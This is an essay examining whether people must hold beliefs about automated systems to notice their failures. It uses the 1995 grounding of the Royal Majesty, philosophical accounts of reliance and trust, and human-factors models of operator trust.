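# Must people hold beliefs about automated systems in order to notice when they fail?

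## What reliance, monitoring and representation mean

Automated systems steer ships and aircraft, sound alarms and recommend decisions, and recent AI systems also carry out work on a person's behalf. These systems sometimes fail, and their designers often leave it to a human user to notice. How people do this is a question for both human-factors research, which studies people working with machines, and the philosophy of mind. Perhaps a person can notice a failure only when events contradict a belief they hold about the system, such as the belief that it is working. Or perhaps habits, skills, feelings and the physical feel of a machine can be enough without any such belief. A shipping accident in 1995 illustrates most of the distinctions needed to address the question.

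### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the following evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody died or was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from testimony, logs and equipment tests.

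The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the receiver and its antenna separated at the connector. The signal returned briefly, then was lost permanently at 13:11. Without the signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point, a compass heading and a speed. The estimate did not account for sideways drift from wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track, while the bridge displays showed it within 200 metres of that track.

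The receiver did give signs of the change. It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for a total of one second. For the rest of the voyage, its screen, about three inches by three and a half, also showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning it had no valid satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it. The receiver also marked its outgoing data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the mark.

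The officers counted on a louder alarm. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded this alarm if that position differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. During earlier spells of poor reception, the alarm had usually gone off, and the map on the radar screen had jumped about. This time the alarm stayed quiet because both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

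Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people depend on machines, that the ship drifted for 24 hours. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours, which fits the length of the whole voyage from the quay. According to the NTSB's logged times, the ship ran aground about 33 hours after the signal was lost.

The officers had other ways of catching the error. Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, showed the right position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the figures from the GPS receiver, so the chart contained the same error. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and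 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The ship was already many miles off its track by then, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had made deliberate cross-checks. The depth alarm, which normally sounded when less than 3 metres of water remained under the keel, was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting, it might have alerted the watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

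At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where and when he expected the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. He could not identify it by eye because of glare from the low sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from BA. After 20:00 the second officer had the watch. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights off the port side, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, BB, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

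### Depending on a system and watching it

To rely on something is to plan or act in a way that depends on its working. The officers relied on the GPS receiver whenever they copied down its figures, and they relied on the position alarm by not checking the receiver's own display. Philosophers disagree about whether reliance is a mental attitude. Lee and See classify it as behaviour, the last step in a chain they adapt from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In their account, beliefs about a machine underlie trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes an intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

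The chain gives belief a place in how people come to depend on machines. It doesn't settle what people need in order to notice a machine's failures, because a person can depend on a machine without monitoring it, or monitor it without depending on it. Monitoring here means whatever makes a person sensitive to signs that a system has failed, whether or not they are deliberately checking. It includes comparing GPS with Loran-C, and also a lookout's eye jumping to white water. Deliberate checking can lapse while the other kind of monitoring continues, which is roughly what happened on the Royal Majesty, where the lookouts kept noticing things.

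A silent failure is one that the system does not signal. The NTSB called the failure in this case "silent", although the receiver did signal it, for one second and then in small letters in another room. Nothing changed at the console, so how silent a failure is depends partly on where the user is. When no signal reaches the user, the fault can be exposed only by the surroundings and what the user brings to them.

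### States of mind that can be wrong

Some of what a user brings consists of representations, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things. A representation's content is what it stands for. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, adds that representation in the robust sense, which Egan traces to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, must allow for misrepresentation. A state that responds to the world but cannot get it wrong would not count. This condition matters for detecting failures. The second officer's state of mind at 21:45, for example, represented the ship as lying in the northbound lane when it was somewhere else.

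A belief-like attitude is a representation that belongs to the whole person and whose content a sentence can express, such as "the autopilot is holding course". Belief is the central case, but degrees of confidence, expectations and acceptance also qualify. To accept something is to take it for granted in one's reasoning for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but decline to accept this until they have tested it, because a fall could seriously injure them. A ship's officer near a shoal could treat a GPS position the same way.

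Subpersonal states belong to some part of the mind or brain, and the person need not be aware of them or able to report them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* gives the early visual cortex as an example of where such representations occur. The Royal Majesty's watch officers may be another example. They all knew what SOL and DR meant, and all testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage. The NTSB suggests that they had seen the letters so often during bad reception that they had perhaps learned to pay them little attention. That learning could consist entirely of changes in how the brain selects what to look at, without any officer ever having thought that the letters were unimportant.

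### Three things an officer might need

If the BB buoy does not appear when it is due, what must an officer have in mind to notice from its absence that something has gone wrong?

One possibility is a belief about the positioning system. The officer believes that the GPS receiver is giving the ship's true position, works out that the buoy should be visible, fails to find it and begins to doubt the receiver. The accident shows a difficulty with this account, because the second officer apparently had plenty of confidence in the GPS and used it to explain the buoy away. A missing buoy conflicts with a set of assumptions (that the receiver works, that the radar picks up buoys, that the buoy is on station), and an officer with strong confidence in the receiver is more likely to doubt one of the others.

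A belief about the ship's position might be enough to notice the failure. Suppose an officer takes over the watch and accepts the position pencilled on the chart without asking where it came from. He believes that the ship is in the northbound lane and that a buoy will soon appear. When it doesn't, he doubts the position and widens the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles. According to the NTSB, the wider range would have shown the second officer Nantucket. The imagined officer now knows that the ship is off course, so he has noticed the navigation failure without thinking about the receiver. He would have to think about the receiver to find the broken connection, but that is diagnosis, which comes after noticing the failure.

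One might object that he has noticed an error in the ship's course but not yet a failure of the GPS. If noticing a failure means concluding "the GPS has failed", it does involve a thought about the GPS. But that thought results from detection, and the dispute is about what has to be in place beforehand. The objection does show that someone who relies only on attitudes about what a system controls can detect a failure only once it has affected the thing controlled. With no wind or current, the Royal Majesty would have stayed close to its track even with a dead receiver, and would have reached every buoy on time. Only someone who looked at the receiver itself would have found the fault.

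The officer might also manage with a trained reaction and no relevant belief. The shipping company's written procedures required officers to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear by the expected time. An officer could practice this rule until he reached for the telephone without forming any belief about the ship or its equipment. This skill looks more like knowing how to do something than believing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not easy to see how know-how could be a kind of belief, unless people hold many beliefs about tiny details of procedure, though some philosophers try to reduce know-how to belief.

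Reacting to a missing buoy is harder to explain than reacting to white water. An officer can see white water, but to notice that a buoy is missing he needs something that carries the information that one is due, whether a time noted on the chart or a state of his brain. The last minutes of the voyage included a reaction of the simpler kind. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered and heeled, and the second officer at once switched from autopilot to manual steering. He testified that he was alarmed and did not know why the ship was leaving its course. He may have acted before he had formed any belief about the fault, but he may equally have been assuming all along that the autopilot was holding course. We cannot tell which from his testimony.

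### The belief requirement and the representation requirement

The belief requirement is the claim that people can detect a system's failures only if they have a belief-like attitude about that system. The representation requirement is weaker: detection takes some representation, which may be subpersonal and may concern something other than the system. The officer who thinks only about the ship's position meets the representation requirement but not the belief requirement. If people can detect failures as he does, the belief requirement is false as a general claim, even if beliefs about equipment often help in practice.

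A single clear counterexample could refute the general claim that people must hold beliefs about an automated system to notice its failures. The best candidates would be people who reliably catch the failures of a system about which they have no belief, expectation or degree of confidence, perhaps because nobody has told them it exists. To support the claim, experiments would have to remove these attitudes and keep everything else the same, including the displays, the person's practice and what the person knows about the thing being controlled. If people then stopped noticing failures across many kinds of task, the claim would look strong. A finding that people who distrust a machine catch more of its errors would be much weaker evidence, because distrust might simply make them look at the machine more often, and an attitude can help people notice failures without being necessary.

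The officers seem to have had beliefs about the GPS and about their position, but these did not prevent the accident. Having such beliefs is therefore not sufficient for noticing a failure. The accident cannot show whether it is necessary, because the people involved mostly failed to notice, and only cases of successful detection can show that.

The most useful evidence on the representation requirement is false alarms at predictable times. If an internal expectation drives detection, a wrong expectation should produce such alarms even when the system is sound. For example, an officer who expects the buoy ten minutes too early should ring the master ten minutes early. It would count against the requirement if people caught failures through direct physical contact with a machine and researchers could explain this fully without any internal state capable of being wrong. Some theorists would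 expect that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists the psychologist James Gibson among those who deny that mental representations exist.

### Two views of belief

How demanding the belief requirement is depends on what a belief is, and philosophers divide broadly into two camps. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content in one's mind, stored or active, that plays the right role in reasoning and action. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards water with little oxygen. He held that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, because indicating it is their function. But he did not think the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, which he said require an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready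 to guide behaviour. On this view, requiring a belief is clearly different from requiring a representation.

Dispositionalists look instead at what a person tends to do, think and feel. Someone who believes that the GPS is working will tend to say so if asked, rely on it when making plans and be surprised to find that it has failed. On this view, anyone who shows enough of this pattern has the belief, whatever mental process produces it. An officer who has steered by the GPS for years, and would be astonished to hear that it had not worked since Bermuda, therefore has much of the pattern that makes up a belief that it works, even if he has never had that thought.

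If depending on a system and being surprised when it fails are part of believing in it, then almost anyone who relies on a system and is startled when it breaks will count as having had the belief. This makes the belief requirement easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. The requirement would be true in those cases, but it wouldn't explain how people detect failures.

Representationalists can also stretch the notion of belief. Many allow implicit beliefs, which a person has not stored but could quickly derive from something stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets, for example, implicitly believes that there are fewer than eleven. An officer who believes that the ship is on track because the GPS shows it could quickly derive that the GPS is working. The officer with the colleague's pencilled position could not, because he does not know that the GPS was involved. He is therefore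 the better test case on the stored-representation view. He also suits the dispositional view, because someone who does not know about the receiver has no tendency to vouch for it or to be surprised when it breaks down, even though his life depends on it.

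## Whether relying is an attitude or a way of acting

The officer who works from a colleague's pencilled position depends on a GPS receiver that he knows nothing about. Philosophers would disagree about whether he also relies on it. Some hold that relying is acting on a belief, so he can't rely on something he has never thought of. Others describe relying as an attitude that can take the place of belief, or as an activity that may involve the receiver whatever he thinks. If relying on a system requires believing that it works, every user who relies on one already holds a belief that its failure would contradict. If people can rely on a system without that belief, some of them must notice its failures in another way or not at all.

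### Acting on a confident belief

Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, uses "reliance" mainly for actions. For Pettit, relying on other people means acting on the premise that they have a certain character or will probably behave in a certain way. Someone who steps on to a pedestrian crossing, for example, relies on drivers to obey the rules of the road. The person must be fairly confident that the premise is true, with a confidence clearly above 0.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Pettit sees no marked difference between relying on people in this way and relying on a bridge, a clock or the weather.

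Pettit's account easily covers reliance on a rope or an autopilot. A climber relies on her rope if she goes over the edge of a rock face because she is confident that it will hold her. A ship's officer relies on the autopilot if he turns to his paperwork because he is confident that it will hold the course. Both act rationally if what they do serves their ends, given what they believe. On this account, reliance goes wrong mainly when the beliefs behind it are poorly grounded.

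In *An Analysis of Reliance*, Black (2017) defines reliance with six conditions, some of which require beliefs. The climber meets the first five if she climbs down, her goal is to reach the ground safely, climbing down will achieve this only if the rope holds, she believes that this is so, and she believes that the rope will hold. The sixth condition concerns why she acts. By this definition, the officer with the pencilled position does not rely on the receiver, because he has no belief that his safe passage depends on it. At most he relies on the pencil mark and the colleague who made it.

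These accounts explain why someone who crosses a bridge in her sleep depends on the bridge but doesn't seem to rely on it. They work less well for desperate people. Suppose a fire is coming up behind the climber, and she goes down the rope because that is her best option, though she gives it only a four in ten chance of holding. Pettit would have to say that she isn't relying on the rope, although her life depends on it and she plans every move as if it will hold. The threshold also describes ordinary reliance on machines poorly. An officer who was only 60 per cent confident in the autopilot would be foolish to leave it unsupervised near a shoal. The confidence a person needs varies with the stakes and the alternatives, so no single threshold fits every case.

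### Planning on a supposition

The philosopher Richard Holton uses the trust fall, in which people let themselves fall into the arms of others, to argue that trust can be voluntary and can go beyond the evidence. As Nguyen recounts the argument in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, those who fall do not know that the others will catch them, and they decide to trust in order to find out. Holton also takes trust to be a kind of reliance, as Marušić (2017) notes in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, so reliance too can begin with a decision. It requires only planning and acting on the supposition that the others will do their part. By this standard, the climber with the fire behind her relies on the rope, and an officer on a trial voyage relies on a new autopilot from the moment he engages it to see how it performs.

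Bratman's notion of acceptance serves a similar purpose. The person in the ladder example believes something but declines to accept it. People can also accept something without believing it. Bratman describes someone who sets out on a difficult rescue, determined to succeed but agnostic about whether he will. He may still have to plan the next day around the rescue's success. In his early work, Bratman thought such planning required a belief in success. Alonso (2020) reports in *Planning on a Prior Intention* that Bratman later dropped this requirement and allowed acceptance instead.

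Alonso gives the fullest account along these lines, and he calls the attitude reliance. He holds that reliance is cognitive, like belief, rather than conative, like desire, meaning that it guides thought and action but does not supply the motive. To rely on something being so is to be disposed to deliberate, plan and act on the premise that it is so. If the climber relies on the rope holding her weight, she will tend to form the intention to climb down, think about which way to go and make particular moves, all on the premise that the rope will hold. Believing that the rope will hold would dispose her to do the same things.

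In *What is reliance?*, Alonso (2014) distinguishes belief from reliance by the standard each has to meet. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, whereas reliance is correct if and only if it provides "sensible guidance", meaning that it guides a person's reasoning in a way that serves the ends and values in play. Alonso makes this the constitutive aim of reliance and uses it to explain why people typically form and revise reliance for practical reasons. A person can decide to rely on the rope because she needs to get down, but she can't, for that reason, decide to believe that it will hold. Strong evidence that it won't hold may still make it psychologically hard for her to rely on it.

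Alonso's main argument, in *Intending, Settling, and Relying* (2017), is that people make plans even when they lack the relevant belief. In his example, he wants to dance a tango with Maria at a party on Saturday, but she is indecisive and has said only that she will let him know. His evidence is neutral, so he believes neither that she will want to dance nor that she won't. Alonso thinks he can still intend that the two of them dance, and plan accordingly, by relying on her deciding to dance. Similarly, a smoker who has failed to quit before can decide to rely on this attempt working. Alonso adds that when a person does have the relevant belief, it gives rise to reliance as soon as it starts to guide a plan, so reliance covers ordinary cases too.

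A sceptic might reply that the smoker and the would-be dancer do have a suitable belief, which is that they have a fair chance. Alonso discusses such replies and finds them inadequate. For machines, I'd make a more modest point in favour of his view. An officer who plans a week's route on the premise that the autopilot will work usually doesn't factor a chance of failure into every step, whatever he would say about its chances if asked.

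### When reliance has to follow the truth

Relying on a statement can serve a person's purpose even when the statement is false. A mathematician who wants to prove a statement false may assume that it is true and derive a contradiction. In Alonso's terms, she relies on the statement within the proof, perhaps while thinking it false, and this guides her well because her aim is to complete the proof.

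The climber's reliance is different, because she will get down safely only if the rope really holds. Alonso calls such reliance truth-directed. It guides her sensibly only if it tracks the facts, so it must include some readiness to stop relying. If she kept planning around the rope after watching it fray to a thread, her reliance would no longer be useful to her in this way. Alonso describes her as disposed to keep relying as long as she finds no evidence, or perhaps no conclusive evidence, that the rope will fail. An officer's reliance on an autopilot is also truth-directed, and it comes with a disposition to stop when signs of failure appear.

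Alonso also says that reliance is justified only if the person has a relevant goal and good reasons to believe that relying will help achieve it. In truth-directed cases, the person must also lack sufficient evidence that the thing relied on is false. He adapts this condition from the philosopher Crispin Wright and offers it as a plausible candidate. A justified belief, by contrast, needs sufficient evidence that it is true. A climber who finds a rope of unknown age at the top of a cliff, and has no evidence about whether it will hold, may therefore be justified in relying on it even though she would not be justified in believing that it will hold.

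A disposition to stop relying when evidence of failure appears explains only part of how people detect failure, because it operates only once the evidence has reached them. The climber could have this disposition and never inspect the rope. The condition on justification is also easiest to meet for someone who never looks for evidence. Nor does that condition settle whether the Royal Majesty's officers "lacked" evidence that was on a screen they had stopped reading. The second officer, who explained away the missing buoy, may still have had the disposition to stop, since people don't always act on a disposition even when the circumstances call for it.

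The attitude Alonso describes counts as belief-like in the belief requirement's sense. If he is right about everyone who relies, every user who relies has a belief-like attitude about something, though not necessarily about the machine. The officer with the pencilled position, for example, relies on the ship being where the chart shows it.

### Reliance as something people do

Many philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance, but Marušić notes that the two respond to different reasons. People rely when there is reason to think relying is worthwhile, but they don't trust because trusting would be worthwhile. A large reward might get someone across a rickety bridge without making them trust it any more. To explain the difference, Marušić proposes that reliance consists in action, while trust consists in a belief held from the participant stance, roughly the stance of someone dealing with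 another as a person whom it makes sense to thank or resent. So trust is a ground for relying rather than a way of relying.

On this view, the climber's reliance is her going down on the rope, and the officer's is his leaving the steering to the autopilot. Alonso and Marušić both explain why practical considerations bear on whether to rely on something, and both explanations work, because an action can be worthwhile and so can an attitude whose purpose is to guide action. To tell the accounts apart, we need a case where someone may be relying on something while doing nothing. Suppose the climber has planned tomorrow's descent around her rope and is now asleep in her tent. Alonso can say that she is already relying on the rope, since the disposition persists while she sleeps. An action theorist will say that she relied on it when she made the plan, or that she will rely on it tomorrow.

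Whether reliance is a state or an act seems to matter little. Schulz (2022), in *Partial Reliance*, follows Timothy Williamson in treating reliance as the mental act of using something as a premise in practical reasoning. He calls the difference from Alonso "largely terminological". He suggests that someone is in a state of reliance if they are willing to perform the act when the occasion arises, which makes the state a disposition to perform the act. This seems right about premises in reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether a person can rely through bodily action alone, with no premise in mind.

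Other views hold that a person relies on a thing only if they depend on it in practice. Kirton argues for this in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (2018) and attributes the same view to the philosopher Matthew Noah Smith's *Reliance* (2010). Kirton calls Smith's account "plan-theoretic" and uses cases of luck to argue that it is either incomplete or makes reliance impossible. He proposes instead that relying on a thing means that it has a role in what one is doing.

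If reliance requires practical dependence, people can be mistaken about whether they are relying on something. Suppose the climber is standing on a wide ledge in the dark and the rope is slack, but she thinks it is holding her up and plans accordingly. She relies on the rope in Alonso's sense, but arguably not in Kirton's, because it is bearing no weight. The officer with the pencilled position is the reverse case. He has no attitude to the receiver, but it plays a large part in how he is navigating. Whether he relies on it depends on whether a thing can have a role in someone's activity without that person having given it one. If it can, he relies on a system without having any belief-like attitude about it.

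Kirton also separates the activity of relying from the state of feeling assured, and treats distrust as wariness rather than a refusal to rely. Someone can therefore rely on a machine while distrusting it, just as a climber can go down an old rope while watching it at every step.

### Relying partly

The desperate climber gave her rope a four in ten chance. In a milder example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, a woman takes an umbrella because she has a 0.4 degree of belief that it will rain. Schiffer used the example to argue against the principle that people should rely in practical reasoning only on what they know. The woman doesn't know that it will rain, but she is surely right to take the umbrella.

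Some philosophers reply that she relies on something she does know, that the chance of rain is 40 per cent. Schulz says instead that reliance comes in degrees. To rely fully on something is to treat it as a fact and weigh one's options as if no other possibility existed. To rely partially on it is to reason from it while taking into account that it may be false. The woman relies partially on its raining, and the principle about knowledge applies only to full reliance. One advantage of this account is that it can apply to people who lack the concept of probability, since they can still be more or less confident of rain. It's harder to see how they could know that the chance is 40 per cent.

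This distinction connects reliance to monitoring more closely than any of the accounts so far. A climber who relies partially on a rope may keep some of her weight on the rock or tie herself to a second rope. An officer who relies partially on GPS may steer by it and compare it with Loran-C every hour. The comparison is part of how he relies on GPS, because he is allowing for the possibility that the receiver is wrong. An officer who relies fully has left that possibility out of his reasoning, so he has no reason to check on that account, though he may still check out of habit or because the master requires it.

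The two standards for proper reliance also lead to different judgments of the Royal Majesty's officers. Under the knowledge principle, full reliance on the receiver became improper the moment its signal was permanently lost, because "the receiver has a satellite position" was then false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Under Alonso's condition, their reliance could have remained proper until they had enough evidence of the failure. The stricter knowledge principle gives the right verdict in hindsight, but it would not have helped the officers on the bridge, where a silent failure looks just like normal operation.

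Schulz cautions that relying more on something, in the everyday sense, does not require being more confident in it. A court may rely more on blood on the defendant's hands than on her motive because blood is stronger evidence of guilt, even if the court is no surer of the blood. Similarly, an officer who is equally confident in the radar and the depth alarm may use the radar far more because it gives him more information. How much people use a device is therefore a poor guide to how confident they are in it.

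### Trust as not asking

Nguyen thinks that reliance leaves out the most important thing about how people live with ropes, phones and search engines, which is that people stop wondering about these things. In his sense, to trust something to do its job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. The attitude has two tiers: a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do its job, and a disposition to deflect questions about that first disposition. He suggests that people adopt such attitudes because they have limited attention and must settle some matters to think about others.

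His example of climbers shows how this differs from relying. A novice halfway up a wall relies on her rope to save her life, but she tests it gingerly and keeps telling herself that it will hold. She does not yet trust it, even if she knows all the reasons why modern ropes don't break in ordinary use. One training method has novices fall on to the rope again and again until they stop worrying. An experienced climber doesn't think about whether the rope is reliable, so she can concentrate on the climb. An officer who switches on the autopilot and never again wonders whether it is steering trusts it in the same way, while one who keeps glancing at the compass relies on it without trusting it much.

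Trust in this sense can vary in strength and can give way, but it takes more to defeat it than to count against a belief. Nguyen gives the example of a friend who knows everything about films. If he has good reason to think she has made a mistake about one cast list, he may question her on that and go on accepting the rest. Trust is also compatible with general doubts. A psychologist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she acts without question on her memory of breakfast. Likewise, an engineer could lecture on autopilot failures in the morning and never question the autopilot in front of him while on watch that afternoon.

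Nguyen also reports losing trust in other drivers after one lost control and hit his car head-on. He relied on them as much as before, and would have given the same estimate of their goodwill and responsiveness, but he had become constantly suspicious. If this is accurate, his vigilance rose while his opinion of other drivers stayed the same, as one would expect if something other than belief controls how much people watch. But this is one man's recollection, and a critic could say that his confidence had dropped further than he realised.

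Many philosophers would deny that any of this is trust, because they think only people can be trusted. Annette Baier held that a person can merely rely on an object, and that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Suppose a colleague passes your door at five to twelve every day, and you use this as your signal to go and teach. If she doesn't appear one day, you may be disappointed, but she has not betrayed you. It would be different if she had promised to knock. Pettit requires that the trusted person be aware of the reliance, and that the person who trusts them expect this awareness to give them an extra reason to prove reliable. The washerwomen of Königsberg relied on Kant's afternoon walk, but they could not claim to have treated him as trustworthy. An autopilot is not aware that anyone relies on it, so nobody trusts one in Pettit's sense.

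Nguyen answers that people do speak of betrayal by ropes, by the ground after an earthquake and by their own failing memory, and that they mean something sharper than disappointment. They feel betrayed by the thing itself rather than its maker. Nobody made the ground, and a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not whether its manufacturer meant well. Nguyen's explanation is that people integrate the things they trust into their own agency, almost as they do their hands. This connects with the question of tools that skilled users stop noticing. He presents this as one form of trust, alongside the forms that only people can receive.

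Which attitude we call "trust" matters little for noticing failures. The washerwomen may not have trusted Kant in Pettit's sense, but if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, they had the attitude that Nguyen describes. People can clearly have that attitude towards a machine, and it affects how much they check. This attitude also differs from the trust that questionnaires measure, which is closer to an expectation that the system will help.

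### Whether smooth reliance is already belief

Alonso cites a widely accepted view that believing something disposes a person to deliberate, plan and act on the premise that it is so, and he describes relying as doing the same. Anyone who holds that beliefs are patterns of disposition can therefore object that what he calls reliance is just belief. On that view, the officer who has steered by GPS for years, and would be astonished to hear that it had failed, already believes that it works and has no separate attitude of reliance. The dispute between Pettit and Alonso would then be partly about words.

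I think the objection succeeds for this officer, but it fails for people who have only some of the dispositions that go with belief. The climber with the rope of unknown age will plan her descent on the premise that the rope will hold, but if asked whether it is sound, she will say that she doesn't know. She would not tell a friend that it was safe, and if it snapped she would be terrified but not astonished. The mathematician goes further and reasons from something she would flatly deny. A dispositionalist has to count these dispositions too, so their own view gives them reason to say that neither woman has the belief.

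The two patterns also change in response to different things. A larger reward for getting down before dark may make the climber readier to use the rope, but no readier to call it sound. This is a better reply than Alonso's main one in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, that belief and reliance are subject to different standards, because a dispositionalist could accept that difference and still find only one state of mind.

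Saying that someone who relies smoothly on an automated system believes it is working leaves out much about how they rely on it. Suppose two ship's officers are equally content to leave the steering to the autopilot. Both would say that it was working, and both would be astonished to hear otherwise. When the ship's wake begins to curve, one looks up, while the other, who has the same view of the wake, goes on writing. On a dispositional account of belief, both believe that the autopilot is holding course, so that belief can't explain why only one of them notices. They differ in what they are sensitive to, which has to be studied by experiment and can't be settled by defining belief.

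### From relying to noticing

Knowing what his reliance consists in would not tell either officer much about his chances of catching a failure. People can also catch failures in systems they don't rely on. An engineer ashore who is comparing an experimental autopilot's track with the planned one may be the first to see it deviate, even though nothing of hers depends on whether it does. So even a correct account of reliance leaves open what it takes to detect a failure. Pettit's confident belief may remain unchanged while a ship drifts, and Alonso's disposition to stop has no effect until the person relying on the system notices a sign of trouble.

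The gap is widest in Nguyen's account. He describes trust as lowering the barrier of monitoring and checking in two ways. The person looks less often, and what they do see has to be more alarming before they ask whether something is wrong. If someone who trusts a machine wholeheartedly is to notice its failure, something other than trust has to alert them, without their having asked that question first.

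Nguyen's example of a failure that people notice is the ground collapsing under someone who is walking and thinking of other things. The walker is shocked at once, without first asking whether the ground will hold. Nguyen's description fits two explanations of the shock. The walker may have expected the next step to meet firm ground, perhaps only at the level of the systems that control balance, and that expectation was broken. The shock may equally be the body's response to falling, which would need no expectation about the ground.

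## Whether reported trust predicts how people depend on a system

To choose between the two explanations of the walker's shock, we would need to know what the walker expected of the ground before it gave way. Human-factors researchers try to collect this kind of information about machines by asking operators how much they trust a machine and recording how they use it. If attitudes control how people depend on machines, the trust ratings should predict use, but across people they barely do. This could be because attitudes matter little or because the ratings measure them poorly.

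### How experience is supposed to lead to use

Much of this research follows Lee and See's model, in which beliefs about a machine affect trust, trust affects the intention to rely on it, and that intention affects reliance. Operators' beliefs come from their experience with the machine, so using it can in turn change those beliefs. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

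The beliefs behind trust can concern a machine's performance, process or purpose. An officer crossing an ocean may trust an autopilot because it has held its course all week, because he understands how it corrects for wind, or because its makers designed it for ocean crossings. Trust based on only one of these can be volatile.

Lee and See describe three routes by which such information affects trust. On the analytic route, the officer works out how likely the autopilot is to fail and what a failure would cost. On the analogical route, he relies on category, rule or reputation, as people do when they trust an unfamiliar engineer because they know how engineers are trained and regulated. On the affective route, his trust depends on feelings that arise when events confirm or violate his expectations, which he may never have put into words. Lee and See think that feelings influence analysis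 more than the reverse. They cite a gambling experiment in which healthy people showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of emotion, before making risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before explicitly recognising them as risky.

The standard model therefore depends less on belief than the chain suggests. Trust as Lee and See define it is a belief-like attitude, since a person can believe "the autopilot will help me." But they also call trust an affective response, and an officer might feel uneasy about an autopilot without expecting anything in particular to go wrong. A single trust rating can't separate that unease from the officer's expectations.

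### Trust in a pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray carried out the best-known experiments on how trust changes, which they published in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one experiment in which each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Lee and Moray fitted this equation to the ratings:

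T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, and t−1 is the previous trial. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation.

Suppose, for illustration, that A₂ is −2, φ₁ is 0.6 and φ₃ is −0.1, and that one fault occurs and leaves performance unchanged. Trust falls by 2 points in that trial. Over the next three trials, it is 1, 0.6 and 0.36 points below where it would have been without the fault. The equation includes only one earlier trial, but trust in that trial already reflects previous events, so a fault has a lasting effect. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that the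 effects of faults were spread over several trials in this way. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) says that Lee and Moray also tried adding earlier trials to the equation, but this did not improve the fit.

The equation has no term for what the operator believes. P and F describe the plant, so the equation would fit equally well whether faults lowered trust through a considered judgement or through a bad feeling. Operators rated their trust after each trial, so if a fault lowered their trust in that same trial, they had already picked up on the fault or its effects. The drop in trust also can't, therefore, have enabled them to detect it.

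Lee and Moray needed ratings of both trust and self-confidence, meaning operators' confidence in their own manual control, to explain when operators used the automatic controllers. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not. For example, an operator who rates her trust at 4 and her self-confidence at 2 would tend to use the controller more than one who rates his trust at 6 and his self-confidence at 8, even though she trusts it less.

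In Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit for human behaviour, but it does not come from trust alone. The biases are each operator's lasting tendency towards manual or automatic control, and Lee's third experiment linked them to general attitudes to automation.

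### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Operators can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds and by carrying on with other work while it is silent. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer calls the first "compliance" and the second "reliance" (described in Patton, 2023, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*). Meyer's "reliance" is much narrower than the general sense of depending on something to work. False alarms mainly make people respond to the alarm more slowly or ignore it, while missed hazards mainly make them less willing to depend on its silence.

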